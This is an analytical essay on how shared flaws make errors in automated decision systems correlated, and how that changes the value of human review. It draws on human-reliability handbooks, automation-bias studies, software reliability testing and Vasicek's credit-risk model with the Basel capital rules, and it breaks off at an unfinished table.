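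One of its examples is a man who checks his own tax return. If he adds up a column the same way twice, he is likely to repeat a slip. Adding from the bottom up makes a repeat less likely, and if he waits until the next day, the second calculation is practically independent of the first. But if he misunderstood an ambiguous instruction on the form, he will probably misunderstand it again however long he waits. The same reasoning applies to an office in which everyone has learned one interpretation of an ambiguous rule. A second clerk will catch the first clerk's bad arithmetic but will agree with the misreading.

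People can also produce common-mode errors, much as programs do. In another of the handbook's examples, a technician calibrates three instruments with the same test equipment. If the technician had a separate 1% chance of getting each one wrong, all three would be wrong one time in a million. But the technician also has about a 1% chance of setting up the test equipment incorrectly, which would throw off every instrument calibrated with it. The handbook estimates that the technician would become suspicious 90% of the time when the second instrument also seemed to need correcting. The probability that all three are wrong is therefore 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, which is a thousand times what it would be if the errors were independent.

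### How much does a second checker add?

For cases without good data, THERP offers five levels of dependence. Let k be the probability that the second checker misses an error when working independently, and let a be the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. The probability that the second checker misses an error that the first has already missed is

a + (1 − a)k.

Yang and Park (2026) show in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that all five of the 1983 edition's equations fit this form. In effect, the second checker repeats the first checker's answer in a share *a* of cases and works independently in the rest. The table applies the equations to two checkers who each miss 1% of errors.

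| Dependence | a | Equation | Second checker misses what the first missed | Errors that both miss, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | k | 1% | 1 |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19k)/20 | 5.95% | 6 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6k)/7 | 15.1% | 15 |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + k)/2 | 50.5% | 50.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100 |

If both checkers have the same miss rate k, a is also the correlation between their misses. The probability that both miss is k × (a + (1 − a)k), or k² + ak(1 − k). Subtracting k², the probability under independence, and dividing by k(1 − k) gives a. "Low" dependence is therefore a correlation of only 0.05, but it makes a double miss six times as likely as it would be under independence. The correlations implied by Kohli's simulated people mostly fall between low and moderate dependence, and those implied by the nine models mostly fall between moderate and high.

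For a routine second check, Swain and Guttmann recommend assuming high dependence, and giving no credit for a third checker. They reason that later checkers do not expect to find anything and may regard the task as make-work. They cite an experiment in an electronics plant in which the first inspection found 45% of the defects and the next two found about 15% each, for a total of 75%. Inspectors found essentially nothing more after the sixth inspection. Three independent inspections, each with a 45% chance of finding any given defect, would have found 83%. The shortfall is modest, but these inspectors knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge. Swain and Guttmann assume that people doing routine work would try less hard.

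A miss rate of 1% is also optimistic. In the handbook, it applies only to hands-on checks in which the checker takes a measurement. The assumed miss rate is 10% for checks with a checklist or written procedure, and 20% for routine checks without one. The reviewers in the running example also miss 20%. Two such reviewers would miss 4% of errors if they were independent, but 12% under high dependence, so the second reviewer would catch only half as many additional errors as an independent one.

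These figures rest mainly on expert judgment, as the handbook states. According to Yang and Park, the degrees of dependence had no documented technical basis, and analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park began to test them with data from students who operated a simplified reactor simulator. For eight pairs of actions, they estimated degrees of dependence from 20% to 100%. This is weak evidence for high values, because each pair had only 12 to 16 trials and both actions in every listed pair had failed together at least once, which pushes the estimates up. The same student also performed both actions in a pair, so the results are of little use for judging two separate checkers. The handbook's levels are useful for seeing how sensitive a calculation is to dependence, but they are not measurements of an operator's own staff.

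### The same recommendation on the screen

A second clerk who receives only the file has some chance to form a fresh opinion, but reviewers of automated decisions usually see the system's answer first. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, in severe cases even against contradictory evidence. It can lead to errors of omission, when people fail to act because the system raised no alarm. For example, a reviewer may ignore a case because the system did not flag it. It can also lead to errors of commission, when people follow a wrong instruction, such as approving a mistaken fraud finding.

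Kahn and colleagues' starkest example is the UK Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches. Theft could plausibly have explained any one shortfall in the accounts, but hundreds of shortfalls should have raised doubts about the software. The people who relied on it found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing.

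A case like this cannot isolate the effect of the machine's answer, because nobody knows what the same people would have decided without it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that can, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received advice without errors. For the other group, the researchers inserted clinically significant mistakes into some of the advice, in three of the six cases according to the trial's registration, as reproduced by Syfrah.

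About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, and the group given flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The physicians had been trained in the technology and were free to ignore it, but these safeguards were not sufficient. Because the groups include physicians who did not consult ChatGPT, the difference between them probably understates the effect of the flawed advice on those who did.

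The trial was small and used invented patients and GPT-4o, which is now an old model. A lower score also does not prove that the physicians settled on the same wrong diagnosis. But it is clear enough how their errors could become correlated, because the flawed advice pushed everyone who read it towards error on the same three cases, while physicians working alone would have made mistakes on various cases.

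Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer working alone would miss 10% of the system's errors, but accepts 30% of its wrong recommendations without real scrutiny. The miss rate rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37%. Two such reviewers would both miss about 14% of errors if their mistakes were independent. If both are persuaded by the same wrong recommendations and review the rest independently, they will both miss 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01, or about 31%. Adding more reviewers who are persuaded by the same recommendations cannot bring the figure below 30%.

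### When a check stops being separate

Swain and Guttmann describe a factory where an inspector had to watch an assembler tighten a part to a specified torque. The inspector was supposed to look up the correct value himself. In practice he asked the assembler for it, then watched the meter while the assembler waited for his approval. The factory could show that two people had been present at every inspection, but if the assembler had the wrong value, so did the inspector. An analyst who assumed the check would catch 90% of errors would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of ten.

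The inspector's eyesight and diligence made no difference, because he had no information of his own. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012), which explains a later method adapted from THERP, gives a similar account of why errors persist. Misunderstanding the situation makes an operator's next error more likely, whereas a slip, such as pressing the wrong button, does not if the operator still understands the situation. A misunderstanding can survive a long delay or a change of crew if the whole organisation shares it. New information breaks the dependence if people cannot easily explain it away. In the paper's example, reactor operators may disbelieve an instrument that shows the coolant level falling, but they have to reconsider when the pumps begin to fail and alarms sound.

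By this standard, HMRC's payroll check was separate, but its staff's review of the travel data was not, however careful they were. Asking reviewers to record their own decision before they see the system's answer should weaken automation bias, but it would not have helped HMRC's staff, because the flaw was in the data.

Assuming that reviewers' errors are independent is most reasonable for slips that different people make on different cases. The assumption is doubtful for hard cases and for rules that a whole office has misread, and it fails almost completely when reviewers can see only the system's own data and conclusions. Errors caused by flaws that reviewers share with the system tend to be the hardest for them to catch.

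This makes the detection probability d in the per-case review rule hard to measure. In nineteen years out of twenty, the running example has only case-specific errors, so an operator that tests its reviewers in an ordinary year learns only how well they catch those. If they catch 80% of case-specific errors but only 40% of the errors from a shared flaw, then even reviewing every decision in the bad year would miss 60,000 of the flaw's 100,000 errors, rather than the 20,000 the operator expected.

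## How does assuming independent errors misprice review?

Correlation does not change the average number of errors. In the running example, the average loss is $2 million a year whether the errors are independent or mostly come from one flaw. The average review also saves $1.60 in both cases.

Correlation does not change the expected loss if p already includes the errors caused by shared flaws. An operator who measured p only in ordinary years has left those errors out of the average and will underestimate the expected loss.

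An operator who assumes that errors are independent misprices review for other reasons. The operator misjudges how much losses vary from year to year, what errors cost when many occur together, how much to trust a clean record, and how much they can learn about other cases by reviewing one.

### The same average from very different years

The table compares the example system with an imaginary one that has the same mean error rate but makes all its errors independently.

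| | Independent errors | Example system |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Average loss per year | $2 million | $2 million |
| Standard deviation of errors | about 100 | about 21,800 |
| Standard deviation of loss | about $20,000 | about $4.4 million |
| Loss in an ordinary year | about $2 million | about $1 million |
| Loss in a flawed year (one in twenty) | does not arise | about $21 million |

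If errors were independent, an operator who set aside $2 million a year would be within $60,000 of the right amount almost every year. With the example system, the same operator would set aside $1 million too much in nineteen years out of twenty and $19 million too little in the remaining year. The chance of at least one such shortfall over ten years is 40%.

Whether this matters depends on who bears the loss. A national government can probably absorb one loss of $21 million about as easily as twenty-one losses of $1 million, so the average is a reasonable guide for a government. The single $21 million loss would bankrupt a lender with $10 million of capital. Such a lender should pay more than the average loss to avoid a flawed year, and banks already face the question of how much more with loan defaults.

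Cui, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning*, similarly criticise the usual ways to score a classifier. They argue that even a measure that averages the size of a classifier's errors is neutral towards risk, so it gives no extra weight to rare catastrophic failures. Their alternative penalises confident mistakes and sensitivity to changes in the data. It can distinguish two models with identical accuracy, but it doesn't replace looking at yearly totals, because a shared flaw can do most of its damage through many small errors.

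### Errors that cost more when they arrive together

In the running example, each error costs $200 no matter how many there are. Real costs can rise faster than the number of errors. An office can correct its usual few thousand mistakes a year with its own staff, but a sudden surge may require temporary workers, leave people waiting longer for their money and lead to lawsuits. Michigan's backlog of more than 26,000 appeals is an example of wrong decisions accumulating faster than they could be corrected.

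Suppose the first 20,000 errors in a year cost $200 each and every further error costs $600. If errors were independent, the higher cost would make no difference, because 20,000 is about 100 standard deviations above the mean. In the example system, a flawed year has 85,000 errors above the threshold. At an extra $400 each, they add $34 million to the loss in that year, raising it from $21 million to $55 million. With a 5% chance of a flaw, the expected loss rises by $1.7 million a year, from $2 million to $3.7 million.

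This is enough to reverse the rule's advice. A review of a random case now prevents an average loss of

0.8 × (0.95 × 0.005 × $200 + 0.05 × 0.105 × $600) = $3.28,

which is more than its $3 cost. The first term in the brackets is for ordinary years and the second for flawed ones. An operator who reviewed every case would spend $3 million a year and cut the expected loss from $3.7 million to $0.42 million. An operator who assumed independence would review nothing.

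This result, however, depends on reviewers catching 80% of the errors from a shared flaw. If they catch only 40%, because they use the same data as the system or make the same mistake, the average saving falls to $2.08 and blanket review again costs more than it saves, even though the expected loss is still $3.7 million.

Costs can also rise more slowly than the number of errors. HMRC's automatic restoration of 5,327 payments must have been cheaper per case than deciding each one separately. If a bulk correction reduced the cost of each error beyond the first 20,000 to $100, the expected loss in the running example would fall by $425,000. Whether correlation makes errors more expensive or cheaper depends on how easily the operator can undo them all at once. A wrongly stopped payment is fairly easy to restart, but a refused mortgage is much harder to put right because the house may have been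 sold to someone else.

### What is a clean record worth?

Operators need an error rate to apply the rule, and they usually take it from past decisions. As the first section showed, a year of a million decisions in the running example tells them only about as much about the long-run rate as 21 independent decisions would. With a 1% error rate, a sample of 21 independent decisions would contain no errors 81% of the time. The standard error of an estimate based on one year is about 2.2 percentage points, more than twice the error rate. Ten years of records reduce it to about 0.7 points, which is still large compared with a rate of 1%.

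Lonkar gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n) as the 95% upper limit on the error rate when n independent decisions contain no errors. By this formula, it takes about 2,995 error-free decisions to show that the rate is below one in a thousand. But Lonkar warns that invoices from the same supplier's template are not independent trials, and that treating them as if they were can greatly understate the uncertainty. This can happen even when an operator makes a million decisions a year, far more than the formula requires.

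If shared flaws last all year, each year counts as one independent trial in the same formula. At 95% confidence, ten years without a flaw rule out only a yearly chance of a flaw above 26%. It would take 59 clean years to show that the chance was below 5%. A system with a 5% yearly chance of a flaw has a 60% chance of going ten years without one, so its operator should expect a clean decade.

Uncertainty about the yearly chance of a flaw can affect the decision to review. At the original cost of $200 per error, reviewing every case pays for itself when the mean error rate exceeds about 1.9%, which happens if the yearly chance of a flaw is above 13.75%. A system at that threshold would still have a 23% chance of going ten years without a flaw. An operator would need 21 years without one to rule out a chance that high with 95% confidence, and few organisations run the same software for that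 long.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study the same problem in safety software. Their example is a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, which assessors used for a safety system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station. Their model includes the probability that the software fails on a given demand and the probability that one failure is followed by another. If tests are independent, software that only just meets the target has less than a 1% chance of passing 50,000 tests in a row. If failures cluster completely, so that the software passes every test or fails every test, the same software has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of them.

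In a simplified calculation using one of their starting assumptions, an assessor begins about 63% sure that the software meets the target and thinks there is a 5% chance that failures cluster completely. After 30,000 clean tests, the assessor's confidence rises to 92%, compared with 98% if the assessor had assumed independence. After a million clean tests, the assessor's confidence falls back to 69%. Software with independent failures would probably have failed at least once by then, even if it met the target, so clustering is now the more likely explanation for the clean record, and if failures cluster, the tests provide almost no information about how likely failures are.

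Salako and Zhao's result is harsher because they calculate the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's beliefs, which eventually falls towards zero as the clean run grows. They suggest ordinary reasons to suspect a long clean run, such as tests that are too easy or a checker that fails to recognise wrong answers. However, their preliminary results show a much less severe problem if the assessor thinks the software may have no faults at all. That applies to many decision systems, since they may have no shared flaw. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) also finds that the effect of assuming independence ranges from negligible to far too large to ignore, and often depends sensitively on the details.

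Salako and Zhao's model treats the software as unchanging, so it cannot represent updates that remove or add faults. Equifax's stuck date, for example, began with a code change. Because a flaw belongs to a particular version of the code, model, rules or data, each update makes the earlier record less informative. Ten error-free years with one date parser provide almost no evidence about its replacement, though they remain evidence about the parts that have not changed and about how carefully the organisation tests its updates.

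Suppose flaws in the running example arrive only with the system's four yearly updates. A 5% yearly chance of a flaw is then about 1.3% per update. After ten clean years the operator has made 40 good updates, but the next one still has a 1.3% chance of introducing a flaw. If the operator moves to monthly updates and tests each no better than before, the yearly chance rises to about 14%. That is just above the rule's threshold for reviewing everything, if a flaw still spoils 10% of the year's decisions. Frequent updates might also fix flaws sooner, which would reduce the damage.

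### Learning about other cases from one review

Suppose an operator expects 1% of a million automated decisions to be wrong, then reviews 1,000 at random and finds 105 errors instead of ten. If it assumes that errors are independent and that the long-run rate is 1%, it must still forecast 9,990 errors in the other 999,000 decisions. It would also have to treat the 105 errors as extraordinary bad luck, which no sensible operator would believe.

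If a factory's production process has a fixed, known defect rate, the number of defects in a sample from a batch is independent of the number in the rest of the batch, so a bad sample is no reason to inspect the rest. The statistician Alexander Mood published the general result in 1943, and Barnett (1991) explains it in *The Validity of Sampling Theory*. The sample still gives some information about the whole batch, because it is part of the batch, but it reduces the variance of the estimated total number of defects only in proportion to the share sampled. Barnett was correcting two authors who had concluded that a sample gives no information about its batch.

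If errors were independent, reviewing 10,000 of a million decisions would reduce the variance of the estimated error total by 1%. In the example system, the same review would be enough to determine whether the year was flawed, if the reviewers judged the cases correctly. The standard deviation of the estimate would fall from about 21,800 errors to about 70 in an ordinary year, or about 300 in a flawed one.

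Even a single review can be informative. Before any review, the chance that the current year has a flaw is 5%. If the first randomly chosen decision is found to be wrong, that chance rises to 0.05 × 0.105/0.01, or 52.5%. If the second is also wrong, it rises to 96%. Most reviews find no error, and each one that does so slightly reduces the chance of a flaw.

This is why the independent model gives no reason to sample cases at random. If the cases look alike and nothing links them, reviewing any one of them saves $1.60 and costs $3. The operator should review all of them or none, depending on whether the saving exceeds the cost. Checking 1% of cases makes sense only if a review has value beyond correcting the case reviewed.

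The flaw costs about $55,000 a day while it lasts, so stopping it a day sooner would pay for about 18,000 reviews. Because the flaw occurs in only one year in twenty, stopping it a day sooner is worth about $2,740 a year on average. In ordinary conditions, a random review costs $3 and saves $0.80 in case-specific errors, so 1,000 reviews a year lose $2,200. On average, the reviews recover that loss if, whenever the flaw occurs, they end it a day earlier than complaints would have. A later section on sampling rates considers whether 1,000 reviews are enough to do so.

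The operator gets this benefit only if somebody acts on what the reviewers find. A reviewer who only corrects the date on one claim saves $200. To get the rest of the value, somebody has to ask why the date was wrong and have the authority to stop the program. Otherwise, corrections achieve as little as the tribunal decisions against Robodebt did.

### Is the system still better than the staff?

A flawed year costs $21 million, which seems like a good reason to keep human decision-makers. A staff who made independent errors in 3% of cases would make about 30,000 errors a year, at a cost of $6 million, and the total would hardly vary. Assuming independence favors the staff in one respect, because real colleagues share some of their mistakes.

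Under the per-case rule, all the staff's decisions are worth reviewing, because each review costs $3 and saves an average of $4.80 (0.8 × 0.03 × $200). The table includes that option but leaves out salaries and the cost of running the system. Including those costs would normally favour the system.

| | Staff, no review | Staff, all cases reviewed | System, no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors left in an ordinary year | 30,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 |
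| Cost of errors and reviews in an ordinary year | $6.0 million | $4.2 million | $1.0 million |
| Errors left in a flawed year | does not arise | does not arise | 105,000 |
| Cost of errors in a flawed year | does not arise | does not arise | $21.0 million |
| Average yearly cost | $6.0 million | $4.2 million | $2.0 million |

On average, the system costs $2.2 million a year less than even the reviewed staff. It is also cheapest under the rising-cost assumption, at $3.7 million without review. The reviewed staff still cost $4.2 million, and the unreviewed staff cost $10 million because they make 30,000 errors every year and the higher charge begins at 20,000. A penalty for large numbers of errors therefore does not automatically favour people.

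The system's advantage depends on how often flaws occur. If a flaw occurred in one year in four, the system's mean error rate would be 3%, the same as the staff's. The break-even chance is lower if reviewers are worse at catching shared flaws than ordinary mistakes. If they catch 40% of the errors from a flaw, the reviewed staff become cheaper once the yearly chance of a flaw passes 16%. The operator may have trouble telling whether its own risk is above or below these figures, since ten years without a flaw do not quite rule out a yearly chance of 25%.

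The staff may also be the better choice if a flawed year causes harm beyond the individual errors, such as lawsuits, a collapse in public trust or the closure of the programme. At the original $200 per error, this extra harm would have to reach $44 million per flawed year to cancel out the system's average advantage over the reviewed staff. That is a large sum for a programme whose errors normally cost $1 million a year, but it is plausible. Equifax agreed to a $100 million class settlement over a three-week fault, although that fault affected about four million people.

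An operator that could not survive a $21 million loss has a simpler reason to keep its staff. Without them, it would save an average of $2.2 million a year but have a 40% chance of ruin within ten years. Insurance might solve this if an insurer were willing to price the risk, but the insurer would have to work from the same short record.

### Models of review that drop independence

Few published models of AI review seem to allow for one flaw affecting many cases. Recent work that drops the independence assumption mostly studies several checkers judging the same case. This is a real problem, as the previous section showed, but solving it does not determine how many cases an operator should check.

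*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) calibrates a model on the votes of 28 language models across four tasks. When committee members' errors are positively correlated, even a very large committee keeps making some mistakes, and the number of votes that should be required for approval can change. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, also assume that AI agents in a group sometimes fail together, and ask when a fixed amount of computing is better used on many agents than on one stronger agent. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) uses a model from reliability engineering to estimate how often an AI auditor misses the same faults as the system it audits.

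*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calculates the cost of wrongly assuming independence within a single case. It considers a person who combines her own estimate with an AI's and treats the two as separate evidence when they overlap. Her expected squared error is

1/T + 2λτ_A/T²,

where λ measures the overlap, τ_A is the precision of the AI's estimate (one divided by its variance), and T is the total precision of her prior belief, her own estimate and the AI's. Suppose her prior has a precision of 1 and both estimates have a precision of 4. Working alone, she has an expected squared error of 1/5, or 0.20. With the AI's help she expects this to fall to 1/9, or 0.11. If the AI's estimate merely duplicates hers (λ = 1), the error is actually 0.21. She has counted the same evidence twice, and would have done slightly better without the AI.

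Models of review costs usually handle uncertainty by varying the average performance of the machine or the reviewer. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* does this carefully, and in one test it lowers the share of detectable errors that the AI flags. If staff check only flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reach the target at the lower rate, compared with 21 when the AI flags every detectable error. If staff also do ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, 25 reach it at the lower rate, compared with 27. The ordinary reviews make the results less dependent on the AI, which would be valuable if the AI had a blind spot. But lowering the average detection rate doesn't model a blind spot, which hides one kind of error wherever it occurs and leaves detection of the rest unchanged.

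Some older models from manufacturing come closer to the problem, because a machine that goes out of adjustment spoils many items for the same reason, as a bad update does. *Economic optimization of off-line inspection* (2000) considers a batch from a machine that can break down at random, and works out which items to inspect and in which order. The order matters because one result can settle the status of many items. If a breakdown spoils everything made after it, a good item shows that all the earlier ones are good, and a bad item shows that all the later ones are bad. An operator could search the same way for the day a flaw entered a decision system.

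The most useful of these older works is Hald (1978), *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*. Hald assumes that a factory's defect rate varies at random from batch to batch, as in the random error rate model, and reports that this usually describes real batches well, except in occasional periods when the process goes out of control and quality drops until somebody notices. For the classical model, where the ordinary defect rate is constant and acceptable, Hald concludes that sampling is useful only as protection against such periods, and that the factory should accept every batch without inspection if they never occur. The operator of the example system is in much the same position, since review loses money on ordinary errors and is worthwhile only if it saves enough in a flawed year to cover that loss.

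Factory models do not transfer perfectly to the review of automated decisions. A factory can hold back a batch while it tests a sample, but a benefits office may have to pay claimants the same day. An inspector can usually measure the defects a worn machine produces, whereas the reviewer of a decision may have no independent way to find the right answer.

### When is the independent model good enough?

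Hald also compares the best sampling plan with one that wrongly assumes a constant defect rate, using an example in which 5% of batches are worse than a critical quality level. If that level is 2% defective, the simpler plan is at least 94% as efficient as the best plan for batches of 500 to 10,000 items. Its relative efficiency falls to 90% for batches of 50,000 and 81% for batches of 100,000, and continues towards zero as batches grow. Wrongly assuming independence therefore does little harm in a small operation but much more in a system that decides a million cases in the same way.

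For automated decisions, the independent model is adequate if three conditions hold. Losses must be roughly proportional to the number of errors, so that an error costs no more in a bad year than in a good one, and the operator must be able to afford a bad year. The operator must also know the long-run error rate well, including the contribution from rare flaws. Finally, reviewing a case must provide no useful information beyond that case.

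A large organisation can come close to meeting the first two conditions by running many unrelated systems. With 100 small systems, each with a 5% yearly chance of a flaw, it would see about five flaws a year. It would soon learn roughly how often flaws occur, and one flaw would have little effect on the total. This works only if the systems are unrelated, so it fails if they share a supplier or data feed.

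The third condition is most plausible where errors have separate causes or where other signals expose a shared flaw almost immediately. A parcel company whose software reads handwritten addresses may meet it. Most misreadings come from individual senders' bad handwriting, and if an update made the software confuse 1 with 7, misdirected parcels would start coming back within days. Reviewing a sample of addresses would reveal little that the returns don't, so the company needs to compare only the cost of a check with the cost of a lost parcel.

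## What does credit-risk modelling add?

A lender with $10 million of capital cannot survive a $21 million loss, so it should pay more than the average saving for anything that makes such a year less damaging. The per-case rule leaves out this extra amount. Banks already calculate it for their loans, where defaults behave much like the errors of an automated system. In an ordinary year, people default for separate reasons, such as an illness or a failed restaurant, and a loan officer who reads the files one at a time finds nothing to connect them. In a recession, thousands of borrowers who seemed unconnected default together.

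Oldrich Vasicek described the best-known model of this problem in a 1987 memo. He extended it to very large portfolios in *Limiting Loan Loss Probability Distribution* (1991) and published the full derivation in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value* (2002). The model carries over to automated decisions with little change.

### The one-factor model

In Vasicek's model, a borrower defaults if their assets are worth less than the debt when the loan falls due. The value of the assets depends partly on the economy and partly on the borrower's own luck. In the equivalent model of an automated system, each decision has a hidden score that depends partly on conditions affecting all the system's decisions that year and partly on the details of the case. The decision is wrong if its score falls below a threshold.

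The score of decision i is

Xᵢ = √R × z + √(1 − R) × eᵢ.

Here z is the state of the year, which is the same for every decision, and eᵢ is the luck of the individual case. Each is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A negative z means a bad year. R is the latent correlation, which sets how much the shared state matters. Vasicek writes it as ρ, but that symbol already has another meaning here. The two parts of the score have variances R and 1 − R, which sum to 1, so the score is also standard normal. Any two scores have correlation R, because z is all they share.

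Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability into a threshold. Setting the threshold at Φ⁻¹(p) makes a decision wrong with probability p over the long run. For p = 1%, the threshold is −2.33.

In a year with a given z, a decision is wrong if √R × z + √(1 − R) × eᵢ is below Φ⁻¹(p). Rearranging this to isolate eᵢ gives the year's error rate:

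Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √R × z) / √(1 − R)).

With p = 1% and R = 0.2, the error rate is 0.46% in a median year (z = 0), 1.8% when z is −1 and 5.5% when z is −2. In one year in a thousand, z falls below −3.09 and the error rate exceeds 14.6%.

This is the random error rate model again, with a particular distribution for Q. Given z, errors are independent, so individual variation averages out over a million decisions and the year's share of errors is almost exactly the rate in the formula. Vasicek corrects for small portfolios by replacing R with R + δ(1 − R), where δ is the sum of the squares of the loans' portfolio shares. With a hundred equal loans, an R of 0.2 becomes 0.208. With a million equal decisions, the correction is negligible. Making more decisions therefore does not reduce the risk from the shared state.

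Suppose a system makes a million decisions a year with p = 1%, and each error costs $200. The average loss is $2 million a year in all three of the following cases. If errors are independent, the worst year in a thousand has an error rate of about 1.03% and a loss of about $2.1 million. In that year, the error rate is about 4.7% and the loss about $9.3 million if R = 0.05, and about 14.6% and $29.1 million if R = 0.2.

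The standard deviation alone does not determine how large a loss a lender should prepare for. In one of Vasicek's examples, with a 1% default probability and a latent correlation of 0.4, the standard deviation of yearly losses is 2.77% of the portfolio. A lender who assumed total losses followed a bell curve would prepare for a loss 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, or about 10% of the portfolio. The correct figure is 11.0 standard deviations, or about 31%.

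### Why R is not the error correlation

R is the correlation between hidden scores, and ρ is the correlation between errors. When errors are rare, ρ is much smaller than R. For p = 1%, an R of 0.2 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.024, and an R of 0.05 to a ρ of about 0.004. The error indicator depends only on whether a score fell below −2.33, so two scores can rise and fall together but seldom fall below that threshold in the same year.

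An operator who measured a ρ of 0.024 and mistakenly entered it in the formula as R would expect an error rate of 3.1% in the worst year in a thousand, when the true figure was 14.6%. The running example's ρ of 0.048 looks small, but it corresponds to an R of about 0.31.

### The Basel capital rule

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for how much capital banks must hold. Its 2004 rules let banks with supervisory approval estimate their own default probabilities and enter them in a formula based on Vasicek's model. The Committee explained its reasoning in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005). Banks lose some money on loans every year. They should treat the average loss as a cost of doing business, cover it from income and provisions, and hold capital for losses above the average.

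The formula takes the default rate in the worst year in a thousand, subtracts the average default rate, and multiplies the difference by the share of a loan that the bank loses when a borrower defaults. For some loans, it also adjusts for the length of the loan. If the model is right, a bank's losses will exceed its capital once in a thousand years on average.

The committee sets R itself. It chose 0.04 for credit cards and similar borrowing, 0.15 for home mortgages, and between 0.12 and 0.24 for large companies. Card-holders tend to get into financial trouble for individual reasons, while the fortunes of large companies depend more on the general economy.

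The committee also wanted the capital for a loan to depend only on that loan, not on the bank's other lending, because it thought most banks and supervisors couldn't handle a more complex calculation. Only models with a single common factor and a very large number of small loans have this property. In such a model the bad state is the same for every borrower, so the capital for the portfolio is the sum of the amounts for each loan. This makes it possible to measure how much a single decision adds to the tail risk.

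### What does the tail loss cost?

Suppose the operator of the running example faces a latent correlation of 0.2 and follows the Basel approach. The loss in the worst year in a thousand is $29.1 million. After subtracting the average loss of $2 million, the operator must keep $27.1 million in reserve, or $27.10 per decision. The owners of that money could earn more by using it elsewhere. If they give up 10% a year (the cost of capital), the reserve costs $2.71 per decision.

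An unreviewed decision then costs an average of $2.00 in errors and $2.71 in capital, for a total of $4.71. A review that removes 80% of losses in every scenario also removes 80% of the reserve, so it is worth 0.8 × $4.71, or about $3.77. That is more than the $3 it costs, so the operator should review every decision. Under the per-case rule, the same review was worth only $1.60, and the operator would have skipped it.

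The table shows how much the value of a review depends on the two assumptions. Reviewing everything pays where the value is above $3.

| R | Error rate in the worst year in a thousand | Value of a review, 5% cost of capital | 10% cost of capital | 15% cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.03% | $1.60 | $1.60 | $1.61 |
| 0.05 | 4.7% | $1.89 | $2.19 | $2.48 |
| 0.10 | 7.7% | $2.14 | $2.68 | $3.22 |
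| 0.15 | 11.0% | $2.40 | $3.20 | $4.01 |
| 0.20 | 14.6% | $2.68 | $3.77 | $4.85 |

At a 10% cost of capital, review pays only if R is above about 0.13. It pays if wrong decisions are as closely linked as mortgage defaults are under the Basel rules. If they are only as closely linked as credit-card defaults, review is worth $2.09, which is less than it costs. Nobody has established which comparison fits automated decisions better, so the reversal is a possibility for an operator to check, not a general result.

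The result also depends on how well review works in the worst year. If reviewers still prevent an average of $1.60 per decision but catch only 40% of errors in that year, the value of a review falls from $3.77 to about $2.60. If they catch none, it falls to $1.44, which is less than under the per-case rule. Review then reduces the average loss, which the operator covers from income, but not the loss in the worst year, so the operator needs a slightly larger reserve than it would without review. For a full review to be worth $3, reviewers must catch about 54% of errors in the worst year.

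An operator who knew the running example's numbers could calculate its worst case without Vasicek's formula. A flaw occurs in one year in twenty, so the worst year in a thousand is a year with a flaw, and the loss is $21 million. The operator needs $19 million in reserve, which costs $1.90 per decision. A review that catches 80% of all errors is worth $3.12 per decision, barely more than it costs. If it catches only 40% of the errors from the flaw, it is worth $1.96.

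Unlike a lender in a recession, the operator can end the bad state. If it stopped every flaw after 22 days, the error rate in a flawed year would be only 1.1% and the capital charge would be about 11 cents per decision. Most of the $1.90 comes from letting a flaw run all year, and reviewing every decision is an expensive way to avoid that.

The charge also assumes that the operator bears the losses from its mistakes. When a benefits office wrongly stops a payment, the claimant bears most of the loss, and the office may need no reserve. Claimants would still prefer a system without very bad years, but a capital calculation gives the office no reason to provide one.

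### Objections to the model

An operator needs R to use the formula, but R is hard to estimate from calm years because each year provides only one value of z. With p = 1% and R = 0.2, the error rate has a 75% chance of staying below 5% for ten years in a row, and those years would provide little evidence that it could reach 14.6%. The Basel Committee had data from several countries but still had trouble estimating R for consumer loans. It "reverse engineered" those correlations from past losses and from large banks' own estimates of the capital they needed.

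The other main objection is to the normal distribution. Vasicek's model combines separate probabilities into a joint one with a formula called the Gaussian copula, which is based on that distribution. Under this formula, the chance that a second decision is wrong when the first is wrong falls towards zero as errors become rarer. At R = 0.2, that chance is 3.4% if errors have a 1% probability and 0.7% if they have a 0.1% probability. A software flaw can behave differently. A date bug may be very unlikely, but once it occurs it affects nearly every claim with an ambiguous date.

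Even a perfectly measured correlation therefore doesn't determine the tail loss. All four systems in this table have a mean error rate of 1% and an error correlation of 0.048.

| System | Error rate in the worst year in a thousand |
|---|---|
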